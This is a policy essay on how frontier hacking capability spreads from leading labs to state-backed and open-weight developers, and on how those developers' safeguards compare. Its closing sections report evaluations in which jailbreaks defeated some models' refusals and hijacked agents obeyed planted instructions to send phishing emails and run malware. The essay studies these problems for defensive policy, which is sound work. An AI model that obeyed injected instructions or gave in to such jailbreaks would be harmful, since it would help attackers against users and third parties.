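# State-backed AI developers with weaker safeguards and the spread of frontier offensive capability

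## The window before a dangerous capability spreads

Some frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, have abilities that their developers consider too dangerous to offer to everyone. The clearest case so far is offensive capability, the ability to find and exploit flaws in software or attack computer networks. The leading labs, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks and restrict access to such abilities. But a restriction works only until another developer builds a comparable model and releases it or hands it to a government. How long it works therefore depends largely on companies that had no say in it.

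### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release it to the public. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), credits the model with finding thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human steering. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, for 27 years, and it let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

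In its own tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, found that Claude Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025 (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). AISI also tested the model on a cyber range, a simulated computer network, where the task was a 32-step takeover of a corporate network. AISI estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the task, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended system.

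There was some doubt at the time about how big a jump this was. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines about fifteen benchmarks and puts the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend at developing exploits, which are working attacks that use a known flaw. The 90% interval is wide, from 3 to 13 months. The case for a jump in finding flaws is weaker. Reported flaws rose sharply, but Anthropic's partners were also spending far more on looking for them, and in the heavily audited code library curl the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Exploit development seems to be what worried Anthropic, though. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, its researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) give it as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

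Anthropic gave the model to some fifty organisations for defensive work and to nobody else. No rule required this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes that the decision did not even follow from the company's own safety framework, so there was nothing in it that a competitor had to copy. And competitors were close. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) had a source saying that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, also for a small set of companies. A week later Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind, and predicted that containment would probably fail because AI companies typically replicate each other's capabilities within months. Six months looks too long in hindsight. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 by early June, and when AISI tested it on the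 32-step range it finished in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI had tried. (A newer version of Mythos Preview managed 6.)

OpenAI at least imposes restrictions, but Anthropic's announcement warned that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to developers with no commitment to deploying them safely. A follower, meaning a developer that reaches a capability after a leading lab has shown it, may keep its model closed. Users can then reach the model only through the developer, who can apply safeguards such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring, account bans and limits on who gets access. Or the follower may publish an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall such a model, and CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and AISI's American counterpart, points out that people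 who host one themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that by the end of September Anthropic was attributing hacking ability of that class to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

### Why a fixed level of capability gets cheaper

A policy on dangerous AI can target the best models of the day or a particular level of ability. The policy analyst Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls these frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A rule about the largest training runs has a frontier target, since it applies to whoever is spending the most that year. The ability to help a novice hack the US power grid is a fixed level, and it stays dangerous long after better models have surpassed it. Toner argues that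 misuse is a matter of fixed levels. An attacker needs only a model that is good enough, even if it isn't the best in the world, and such models keep getting cheaper.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out why. Write *i* for the money a developer spends on computation for training, and *p* for the performance of the resulting model. Then

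*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *f*ₕ converts dollars into computing operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Better chips improve *f*ₕ: the computation that a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms improve *f*ₐ: in image recognition, the computation needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Multiply the two and a fixed result costs about a thirteenth as much after two years. Real cases fall in the same region. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. These are old figures, and recognising images is not hacking, so the rate is only a rough guide. There is much less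 reason to doubt the direction.

The same efficiency gains also push the frontier forward. Pilz and colleagues call the falling price of a given level of capability the access effect, and the rising capability that a given budget buys the performance effect. Suppose nobody can yet build a model with some dangerous ability X. The biggest spender will build one first. Later a mid-sized company can afford to build one, and eventually an individual can, but by then the biggest spender's models are far more capable and probably have new abilities that no one else's have. A leading lab can therefore stay ahead indefinitely without stopping others from eventually getting X.

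A lasting lead still helps defenders, because the leader can use its better model to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues caution that some fields, and they suspect biotechnology is one, may favour the attacker so heavily that a better model does not help much. They add that the advantage disappears if performance hits a ceiling, because followers can catch up once more computation no longer makes a model more useful.

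Their basic model also assumes that people use only AI models they trained themselves, though they later drop this assumption. It is the assumption that matters most for the spread of hacking ability, because a criminal group with no data centre can use a model once somebody with a large budget publishes the weights, without waiting for training costs to fall to its own budget.

### Keeping capabilities scarce, or adapting to them

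Toner's essay argues against a proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper calls for governments to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, much as they keep fissile material from them. States would license and track high-end AI chips, which could report their location and shut down if they were taken into a prohibited country. Developers would guard their model weights against insiders and well-resourced terrorists, and add safeguards that detect and block malicious use. The paper emphasizes chips most, partly because they are physical objects that inspectors can count, and partly because the computation that goes into a model correlates at over 95% with its benchmark performance.

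Toner answers with a thought experiment in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first inspectors would watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She argues that AI is similar, because often only a couple of years pass between a task needing a world-class computing cluster and the same task running on a gaming chip. The 95% correlation does not contradict this. It shows that models with more computation behind them tend to be better, but matching last year's ability could still take a fraction of the computation this year.

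Over five or ten years Toner seems to me​​ant to win this argument.

 

Falling costs favour her more each year, but their effect over a few months is less clear. At the rates above, the cost of a fixed result only about halves in seven or eight months, which doesn't help a terrorist group without a computing cluster. The group gets the capability within that time only if a well-funded developer publishes it. Hendrycks and colleagues think that publicly releasing weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower.

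The two sides are also closer than they sound. Toner supports some delay, including keeping new frontier models private for months or years before open equivalents appear, but she opposes trying to make the delay permanent. She finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of a year or two.

Toner wants to use the delay as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For hacking, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best available models into defensive software before equivalents become common, and planning for recovery from a major attack. Developers and governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, and forecasters can lengthen it by predicting the capability earlier. She does not promise that these measures will be enough. Several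 threats could arrive at once, and a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave hardly any buffer.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes more fully what people could do with the time. It divides the path to harm into five steps: a capability's development, its spread, its use, the initial harm and the wider damage that follows. Restrictions act on the first two steps, while adaptation takes the spread as given and acts on the rest through avoidance, defence and remedy. For a terrorist attack on a power grid, avoidance means making the attempt harder or riskier, such as through international agreements to track and prosecute attackers. Defence means making the attempt fail, such as by using AI to find and patch flaws first. Remedy means limiting the damage from a successful attack,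 such as with backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

These measures take anywhere from days to years. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. Hendrycks told Goldstein that power plants and water systems often go years without updates, because their parts have to keep working together and one failure can cause others. A few extra months are plenty of time to patch a web browser but may make no difference for a water system.

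### How other developers set the length of the window

The window is the time between a capability's first demonstration and its availability to a given class of attacker. For availability to the public, two quantities per developer determine it. One is the developer's lag, the time between the capability's first appearance at the frontier and the developer's reaching it; the leader's own lag is zero. The other is the holding period, the time for which the developer keeps the capability restricted after reaching it. The public gets the capability from whichever developer releases it first, so

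window = the smallest value, over all developers, of (lag + holding period).

In this example, a leader withholds a capability for 12 months. Follower B reaches it at month 7 and releases it half a month later. Follower C reaches it at month 9 and releases it immediately. These lags are invented but plausible, since AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) cites a July 2026 estimate that open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months. The table shows each developer's release month and the resulting window.

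| Case | Leader | B | C | Window (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 12 | 7.5 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Leader withholds for 24 months | 24 | 7.5 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Leader releases after 4 months | 4 | 7.5 | 9 | 4 |
| B holds for 3 more months | 12 | 10.5 | 9 | 9 |
| B and C each hold for 3 more months | 12 | 10.5 | 12 | 10.5 |

The leader's restraint provides a window of 7.5 months, and holding back for longer does not extend it. Even doubling the leader's holding period to 24 months has no effect. If B holds back for three more months, the window grows by only 1.5 months, because C then releases first. Gaining the full three months requires C to wait as well.

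Followers can have holding periods in practice, as the delayed release of GLM-5.3's weights shows. The reporters Baptista and Chen covered the delay in August 2026, and an analyst in Beijing told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. A developer can also release a model while withholding a dangerous capability. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that detect hacking requests and pass them to a weaker model. The holding period in the formula applies to the capability, so the one for hacking continued after Fable 5's release.

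Two things complicate this arithmetic. First, the followers' lags depend partly on what the leader does. Once a leader offers a model to customers, even with safeguards, a follower may be able to train its own model on the outputs (distillation) and arrive sooner. Second, defenders cannot prepare for something they have not heard of. Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, according to the system card, and the public announcement came six weeks later. If followers' lags run from February, most defenders lost those six weeks, though some of Anthropic's partners had the model before the announcement. Conversely, a forecast that arrives a month earlier gives defenders a full extra month to prepare, regardless of how many followers there are or what they decide.

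A state can get a capability before it is available to everybody. A state-backed developer is one that a government owns, funds, directs or can compel to share its work, and the backing can be strong or slight. If B's government can demand access to B's models, it has the capability at month 7, when B does, whether or not B releases them. It may have the capability earlier if officials can use unfinished versions or if the state has a faster programme of its own. For a state, then, the window is the smallest *lag* among the developers whose work it can obtain, and the holding period does not count.

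Theft can shorten the state's window much further. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that AI companies could secure their weights against the most capable states; trying could take years and would drive away much of the foreign talent the companies depend on. A state that steals the leader's weights in the first month lags by about one month, while the public still waits until month 7.5. Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy more or less accepts theft by these states and concentrates on terrorists.

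There are therefore two windows, one for states and one for everyone else, and a measure can lengthen one without changing the other. If B agrees to hold back its release for three more months, criminals get the capability at month 9 instead of month 7.5. B's government still gets it at month 7, and now has it for two months before the public does instead of half a month. The delay gains time for a hospital worried about ransomware gangs, but not for a defence ministry worried about B's government.

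### The unilateralist's curse

A long public window needs every capable developer to hold, and one release ends it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study situations of this form, in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everybody and each member relies on their own judgement. Suppose that the step is in fact harmful. Each member estimates its value with some random error, and anyone whose estimate comes out positive goes ahead. The average estimate may be quite accurate, but it is the most optimistic member who decides. If each of *N* members has a probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, the probability that at least one does is

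*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If five developers each independently have a 20% chance of releasing a dangerous capability, the chance that none of them releases it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that at least one does is therefore about 67%, even though each one probably won't. With ten developers, it is 89%. To bring the risk for five developers down to 20%, each would need to have only a 4.4% chance of releasing it.

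A dangerous capability can spread without recklessness or greed. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew its mechanism, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War.

The 67% figure assumes that the five developers decide independently, which they probably do not, because they read the same test results and watch what the others do. If all five always made the same decision, the risk would be 20%. If they shared some of their judgement, it would be between 20% and 67%. On the other hand, the model could understate the risk because it assumes that every developer is trying to serve the common good and publishes weights only through misjudgement. A follower might instead publish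 them to win customers or because its government wants it to.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy they call the principle of conformity. Under it, members of a group who care about the common good should become more reluctant to act alone, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. In one version of their model, the estimated benefit at which a member should act rises to 0.54 standard deviations for two members and to 1 for four. A leading lab might well accept that. But the principle gives a developer with other aims no reason to hold back, and a single such developer is enough to end the window.

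The number of developers with a capability also grows as the access effect lowers its cost. Each new developer can shorten the public window but cannot lengthen it. If two more reach the capability before any of the first five has released it, and they are just as likely to release it, the chance that at least one does so rises from 67% to 79%.

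## Who the other developers are and how states back them

The public's window ends when a follower releases a model, and a government's window ends when a follower lets its officials use one. Owners have some influence over both decisions, but that influence is weaker and less uniform than the term "state-backed" suggests. The table groups the main developers outside the leading labs by ownership. It has no separate row for companies that a government could legally compel to help, because nearly all of these developers would belong in it.

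| Type of developer | In China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Technology Innovation Institute (Abu Dhabi) |
| State-controlled company | China Telecom | Sber (Russia), Humain (Saudi Arabia) |
| Private company with state investors | Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek | Mistral (France), xAI (US) |
| Private company without a major state investor | Alibaba, Tencent | Meta (US) |

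The closest followers are all private companies. In June 2026 Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released GLM-5.2, which matches models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at long tasks that a model carries out by itself (agentic work), according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. A month later Moonshot released Kimi K3. Moonshot itself ranked the model above every rival except Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). AISI has since found that a successor, K3.1 Pro, performs comparably to Anthropic's Mythos 5.

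DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with other Chinese developers, and the leader changes over time. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it the best Chinese model to date, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI also noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at this level.

### Who owns the Chinese companies

Professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu in 2019. Before its stock-market listing, the company raised over 8.3 billion yuan (roughly $1.2 billion) in eight rounds. Its investors included state-owned capital, according to a summary of the prospectus on the brokerage site Webull. The controlling shareholders are two individuals, the founder Tang Jie and the chairman Liu Debing, according to Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* (2026). Zhipu depends less on state investors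 than it once did. It was worth $7.1 billion when it listed in January 2026, according to Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026), and $119 billion in late June, when it was planning a multibillion-dollar share sale that could raise more than all eight earlier rounds combined.

Moonshot has a similar mix of investors. Yang Zhilin, who had worked at Google and Meta, co-founded it in 2023, and its backers include Alibaba, Tencent and several venture funds. In May 2026 it raised over $2 billion from a group that included the state-owned telephone company China Mobile, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). The state has a larger interest through a Shenzhen investment fund that holds 11.76% of the company. *全明星股东阵营* (2026), a Chinese press item on Sina, reported that the national pension reserve put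 up 29.37% of the fund's money and a company owned by the city of Shenzhen put up 22.03%. That gives the two bodies a combined interest of about 6% in Moonshot. Although they supplied more than half of the fund's money, the manager normally votes the shares in this kind of partnership.

DeepSeek had no outside investors until 2026 because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. When it raised money that June, Liang led the round himself and so kept control of the company. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that Liang repeatedly told investors he was still pursuing artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

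A second round in the autumn brought in many more investors, including, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* cites company registration records showing that the new investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. China Mobile and an entity under Citic Securities, a brokerage whose largest shareholder is a state conglomerate, each supplied about 7.7% of the partnership's money. Each therefore has an indirect stake of about 1.3% in DeepSeek, which carries very few votes. If the reported total of 105.5 billion yuan is right, each paid about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion).

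Alibaba, a listed conglomerate, funds its Qwen models from its shopping and cloud businesses. It also owns stakes in Zhipu and Moonshot. Tencent, another private-sector internet company, has invested in both of those start-ups and in DeepSeek. Tencent therefore probably has a wider reach across the three than any other shareholder, including any arm of the government.

China's state-founded laboratories are further from the frontier. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence started in 2018 with support from the city and the science ministry. In 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, then one of the largest models, but it has since concentrated on research tools, such as models that help search engines match texts by meaning. Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes the Intern family of open-weight models, including some for scientific work. The laboratories' larger contribution to the race may have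 been people such as Tang Jie, who led the Wu Dao project while he was building Zhipu.

### The US restriction lists

The US Commerce Department keeps the Entity List, and a supplier needs a licence to sell American technology to anyone on it. The department added Zhipu and nine related companies in January 2025 on the grounds that they advance China's military modernisation through AI research (Federal Register, 2025). An accompanying Bureau of Industry and Security press release, *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), repeats the charge in general terms.

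In March 2025 the US government also added the Beijing Academy to its export control list, along with other Chinese organisations it accused of seeking advanced know-how for military purposes. ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* reports that the academy said it was "shocked" and described itself as a private non-profit. "Private" is a doubtful description given the academy's origins, though it may be legally accurate.

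DeepSeek is not on the Entity List, although a committee of officials from several departments approved it for listing in 2025. The administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Reuters broke the story, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times retold it in *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), along with the foreign ministry's complaint that the US stretches the idea of national security. The committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one (Federal Register, 2025). A company can therefore stay on the list after the reasons for listing it no longer apply, and a company that isn't on the list may have been left off for diplomatic reasons.

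The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" has a different legal basis, Section 1260H of a 2021 defence act. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) added Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026, giving brief grounds. Alibaba is "indirectly affiliated" with the commission that holds the central government's shares in state companies, and it counts as a contributor to the defence industry because of its affiliation with the ministry that regulates industry and information technology. The electric-car maker NIO is listed for almost the same reasons. For Tencent, the notice gives only an indirect affiliation with the army. These grounds are much weaker than those for the security company 360, which is listed for direct and indirect affiliation with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

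Alibaba and Baidu strongly reject the label, as Liu (2026) reported in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*. The Pentagon had announced a nearly identical list in February and then withdrawn it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The section itself imposes no immediate penalty for being listed. But according to another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), a listing exposes business partners to limits on US federal contracts and on exports to military users, and makes later investment sanctions more likely.

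Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek are not on the Pentagon's list, although China Mobile and China Telecom, which invest in some of them, are. This may be partly because the law covers only companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. Still, a ranking of Chinese developers by closeness to the army would put Alibaba above Zhipu if based on the Pentagon's list, and below it if based on the other.

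### How the Chinese state can influence developers

Investment is the most visible form of state support, and it extends well beyond the makers of language models. A Chinese national AI fund, which started in 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, has agreed to invest in a company that makes video-generating models, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou's Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026). Such money lets a company buy more computing power, which may help it catch up with the leading developers. It does much less to give the state influence over what the company releases, at least when the state's shareholding is as small as it is in DeepSeek. There is no public record of a state shareholder ordering or blocking the release of a model.

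Shanghai and other cities have also subsidised computing by offering AI companies "computing vouchers", which pay part of the bill for renting time in a data centre. These help small companies most. A developer that has just raised 100 billion yuan does not need vouchers, though it may be badly short of chips, which vouchers cannot buy.

Procurement has probably mattered more to Zhipu. The Exchange Asia's *China's AI Firm Zhipu Rises On Debut But Trails Hardware Peers* reports that the company's backers, including local government funds, helped it win contracts with state-owned enterprises that wanted customised AI systems. Zhipu's revenue in 2024 was only 312 million yuan (about $43 million), so a few large customers could have accounted for much of it. A contract also gives a state customer early experience with a company's models without legal compulsion.

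Regulators have shown more direct power than investors have. Moonshot had an overseas holding company, which Chinese start-ups commonly use to take foreign money more easily. Osawa reported in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* that Moonshot had to unwind this structure before listing, after new action by Chinese regulators. It now has a Chinese parent company, which leaves its owners with less protection under foreign law.

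Regulation also affects the models, since Chinese rules require public chatbots to follow the state's line on political subjects. In a CAISI test, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points when the questions were in Chinese, but only 7% when they were in English. This looks more like compliance with home-market requirements than an effort to spread propaganda abroad, though the test cannot establish the company's motives.

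The Communist Party also has a formal place inside private companies. Its constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three members, and company law requires employers to provide the conditions for that organisation's activities. Large technology companies have party committees. Their role varies, and little is public about whether they take part in decisions on AI models.

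The most important lever for the state's window is the legal duty to help the intelligence services. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets the agencies ask for such help. The law does not mention AI, but nothing in it obviously excludes a model's weights, or an unreleased version without safeguards. There is no publicly known case of the agencies using the law to get a model. This is weak evidence that they have not, because a company that complied would have to keep it secret.

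If the duty works as written, a hedge-fund manager's private project can end China's own window as well as a state laboratory can, so ownership hardly matters. The government's head start over everyone else may be short, though. Moonshot launched K3 in mid-July and published the weights on July 27, according to *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). Compelling access after the launch would have given the government a head start of less than a month, while access during development could have given it a longer one.

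### National programmes elsewhere

The Gulf states can fund frontier AI but have not yet built frontier models. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, published the Falcon models, one of which briefly topped a well-known ranking of open models in 2023. In 2025, a university in the same city released K2 Think, a reasoning model its researchers made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 further. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which builds data centres and an Arabic language model.

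Gulf governments have come closer to frontier AI by investing in companies that develop it. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX invested in OpenAI in 2024, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in both Anthropic and xAI. A minority stake does not give Qatar control of Anthropic's models, so it does not make Anthropic a Qatari state-backed developer. By the same reasoning, China Mobile's 1.3% stake does not by itself make DeepSeek a Chinese state-backed one. But DeepSeek is also subject to Chinese law, and Qatar has no comparable legal power over Anthropic.

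Russia's main state-backed developer is Sber, the country's largest bank, in which the state holds just over half of the shares. Sber develops the GigaChat models and has published the weights of some of them. The state clearly controls the bank, but the models have mostly served Russian-language users and are not near the frontier. South Korea pays for competing teams to build national models, and India subsidises computing for selected start-ups. Both countries want models that work well in local languages and do not depend on a foreign supplier.

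None of these programmes is likely to determine how long the window for hacking lasts in the near future, but they can still benefit when someone else ends it. In K2 Think, an ordinary civilian project, a government-funded team took another country's open weights and improved them for its own purposes. A military team could do the same in secret.

### Western developers outside the leading labs

If Mistral in Paris or Meta in California published weights with a dangerous capability, criminals would have it just as they would if Moonshot had published them. Meta did more than any other Western company to make open weights normal, with the Llama models it released from 2023 on. In 2024 Chinese researchers with ties to the People's Liberation Army published work on a chatbot for military intelligence that they had built on an early Llama model. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the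 company had no means of enforcing this in Beijing.

Mistral fits the definition of a private company with state backing about as well as Moonshot does. France's public investment bank owns a share of it, and the French armed forces have an agreement to use its models. Mistral has published the weights of many of its models. Elon Musk's company xAI, whose safety practices have drawn criticism, has so far kept its newest models closed and published older ones. It launched Grok 2 in August 2024 and released the weights a year later. A year's delay would be useful if every follower kept to it.

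These companies have fallen behind, at least in open weights, and that is the main thing keeping them from ending the window first. If Moonshot's ranking of K3 was fair, that open-weight Chinese model was ahead of every model, open or closed, that xAI, Meta and Mistral had released by July 2026. Leading labs sometimes publish weights too, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025. CAISI found that a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss had at the same age. In CAISI's tests, gpt-oss was well behind OpenAI's GPT-5 at hacking, so OpenAI had not published the weights of its most capable model.

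### Whether Chinese developers are arms of the state

People who treat Chinese developers as arms of the state have evidence for doing so. The government can secretly compel these companies to help it and can make them restructure. Officials also treat the companies' success as a national achievement. The Beijing city government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) promoted Zhipu's listing as a milestone for the city, and Moonshot's founder has appeared four times on the state broadcaster's main evening news, according to Sina. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was "quite possible" that China privately had "really, really good" models. He offered no evidence, but outsiders would probably not have seen any because intelligence work is secret.

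However, the companies' actions look commercial. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, a projection from current subscriptions and contracts, rose from $200 million in April 2026 to $300 million in June, and the company judged that the time was right to go public. It was already preparing to list when K3 came out in mid-July, and soon afterward it asked its investors to approve a listing in Hong Kong. A funding round that had aimed for $1 billion to $2 billion raised $3.5 billion. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* that by September Moonshot was considering a second listing in Shanghai, partly because it needed cash.

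Giving away the weights fits this plan because other companies can help serve the model. Demand for K3 strained Moonshot's computing capacity, so it could not serve every customer itself. China Money Network reports that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for them to host the model and share the revenue. A company acting mainly for Chinese intelligence would have little reason to put its best model into American data centres and more reason to keep it secret, since publication gives every rival government the same capability.

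Commercial and state motives can coincide. Open Chinese models are cheap and attract users around the world, which suits both Moonshot's investors and a government that wants influence over technology abroad. When the two motives conflicted over Moonshot's corporate overhaul, the regulators won. That dispute concerned company law and not the release of a model, but it leaves little doubt that Beijing would also get its way on a release if it cared enough.

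American labs work with their government too. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a few weeks, while the administration argued over how they should be released. If "state-backed" means that a government can fund or direct the developer, every leading lab is state-backed to some degree.

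American and Chinese developers differ in what they can do when they disagree with their governments. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms for military use of its models, and it went to court when the government retaliated. No Chinese developer is known to have fought its government in this way, and one that tried would probably have little chance in Chinese courts. So a defence ministry in Europe or America has good reason to assume that Beijing can use anything a Chinese developer has built, even without proof that it has done so.

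For a hospital worried about ransomware, the problem begins when a model's weights become public. The companies' finances are a better guide to whether that will happen than their ties to the Chinese Communist Party. If Moonshot publishes weights partly because it lacks the chips to serve its own customers, US chip restrictions may slow its next model but also make the company more eager to release it openly.

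## How their safeguards compare

When people call a developer's safeguards weak, they may mean that its models refuse very little, that the company does little testing and makes few safety commitments before a release, or that nobody can monitor users afterwards and cut them off. These weaknesses don't always occur together. Moonshot could train a model to refuse every hacking request, but once it had published the weights, it couldn't tell who was using them or for what.

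### Why control over access matters most

A model's refusals come from its training, so they are part of the weights. People who download the weights can modify them, including the refusals, and get none of the filters, logs and account checks that surround a closed model.

Safeguards on closed models can fail too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals on many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can patch the models they serve, and every user then gets the patched version. The developer of an open-weight model can fix a jailbreak only in a later release, and anyone can keep using the old version.

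The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so companies that host them keep some control over their use. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That is far too many for an ordinary computer, so most people will use it through a hosting company. These companies can add their own filters, and Mistral has released a small model, Shieldstral, that screens text and images for them. But an attacker who can rent a few servers can run the model without a filter.

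With open weights, most of the protection has to come before publication. It depends on how the developer trains and tests the model, and on whether it publishes the weights at all.

### What the models refuse

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure of the three responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions that an outsider had planted to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

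CAISI was not neutral. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the announcement quotes the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". Some of the gap may also exist because CAISI used a common jailbreak, which American companies had probably trained their models to resist. But attackers use common jailbreaks too, so DeepSeek's failure to train its models to resist this one was a real weakness.

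Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did better on this kind of test the following summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model with 30 requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage or evading a network's defences. It then repeated the requests using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. GLM-5.2 refused most requests both times, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

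GLM-5.2's safeguards did much worse in a second test. CAISI gave the model ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model works step by step towards an exploit for a known flaw in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. The testers counted how many messages, up to 300, a model completed before it refused or a filter blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with hacking when the request is not openly malicious. This is a large gap because security engineers also build exploits to test their own companies' software, and a criminal can ask for the same work without mentioning a crime.

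In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but still much more often than the American ones.

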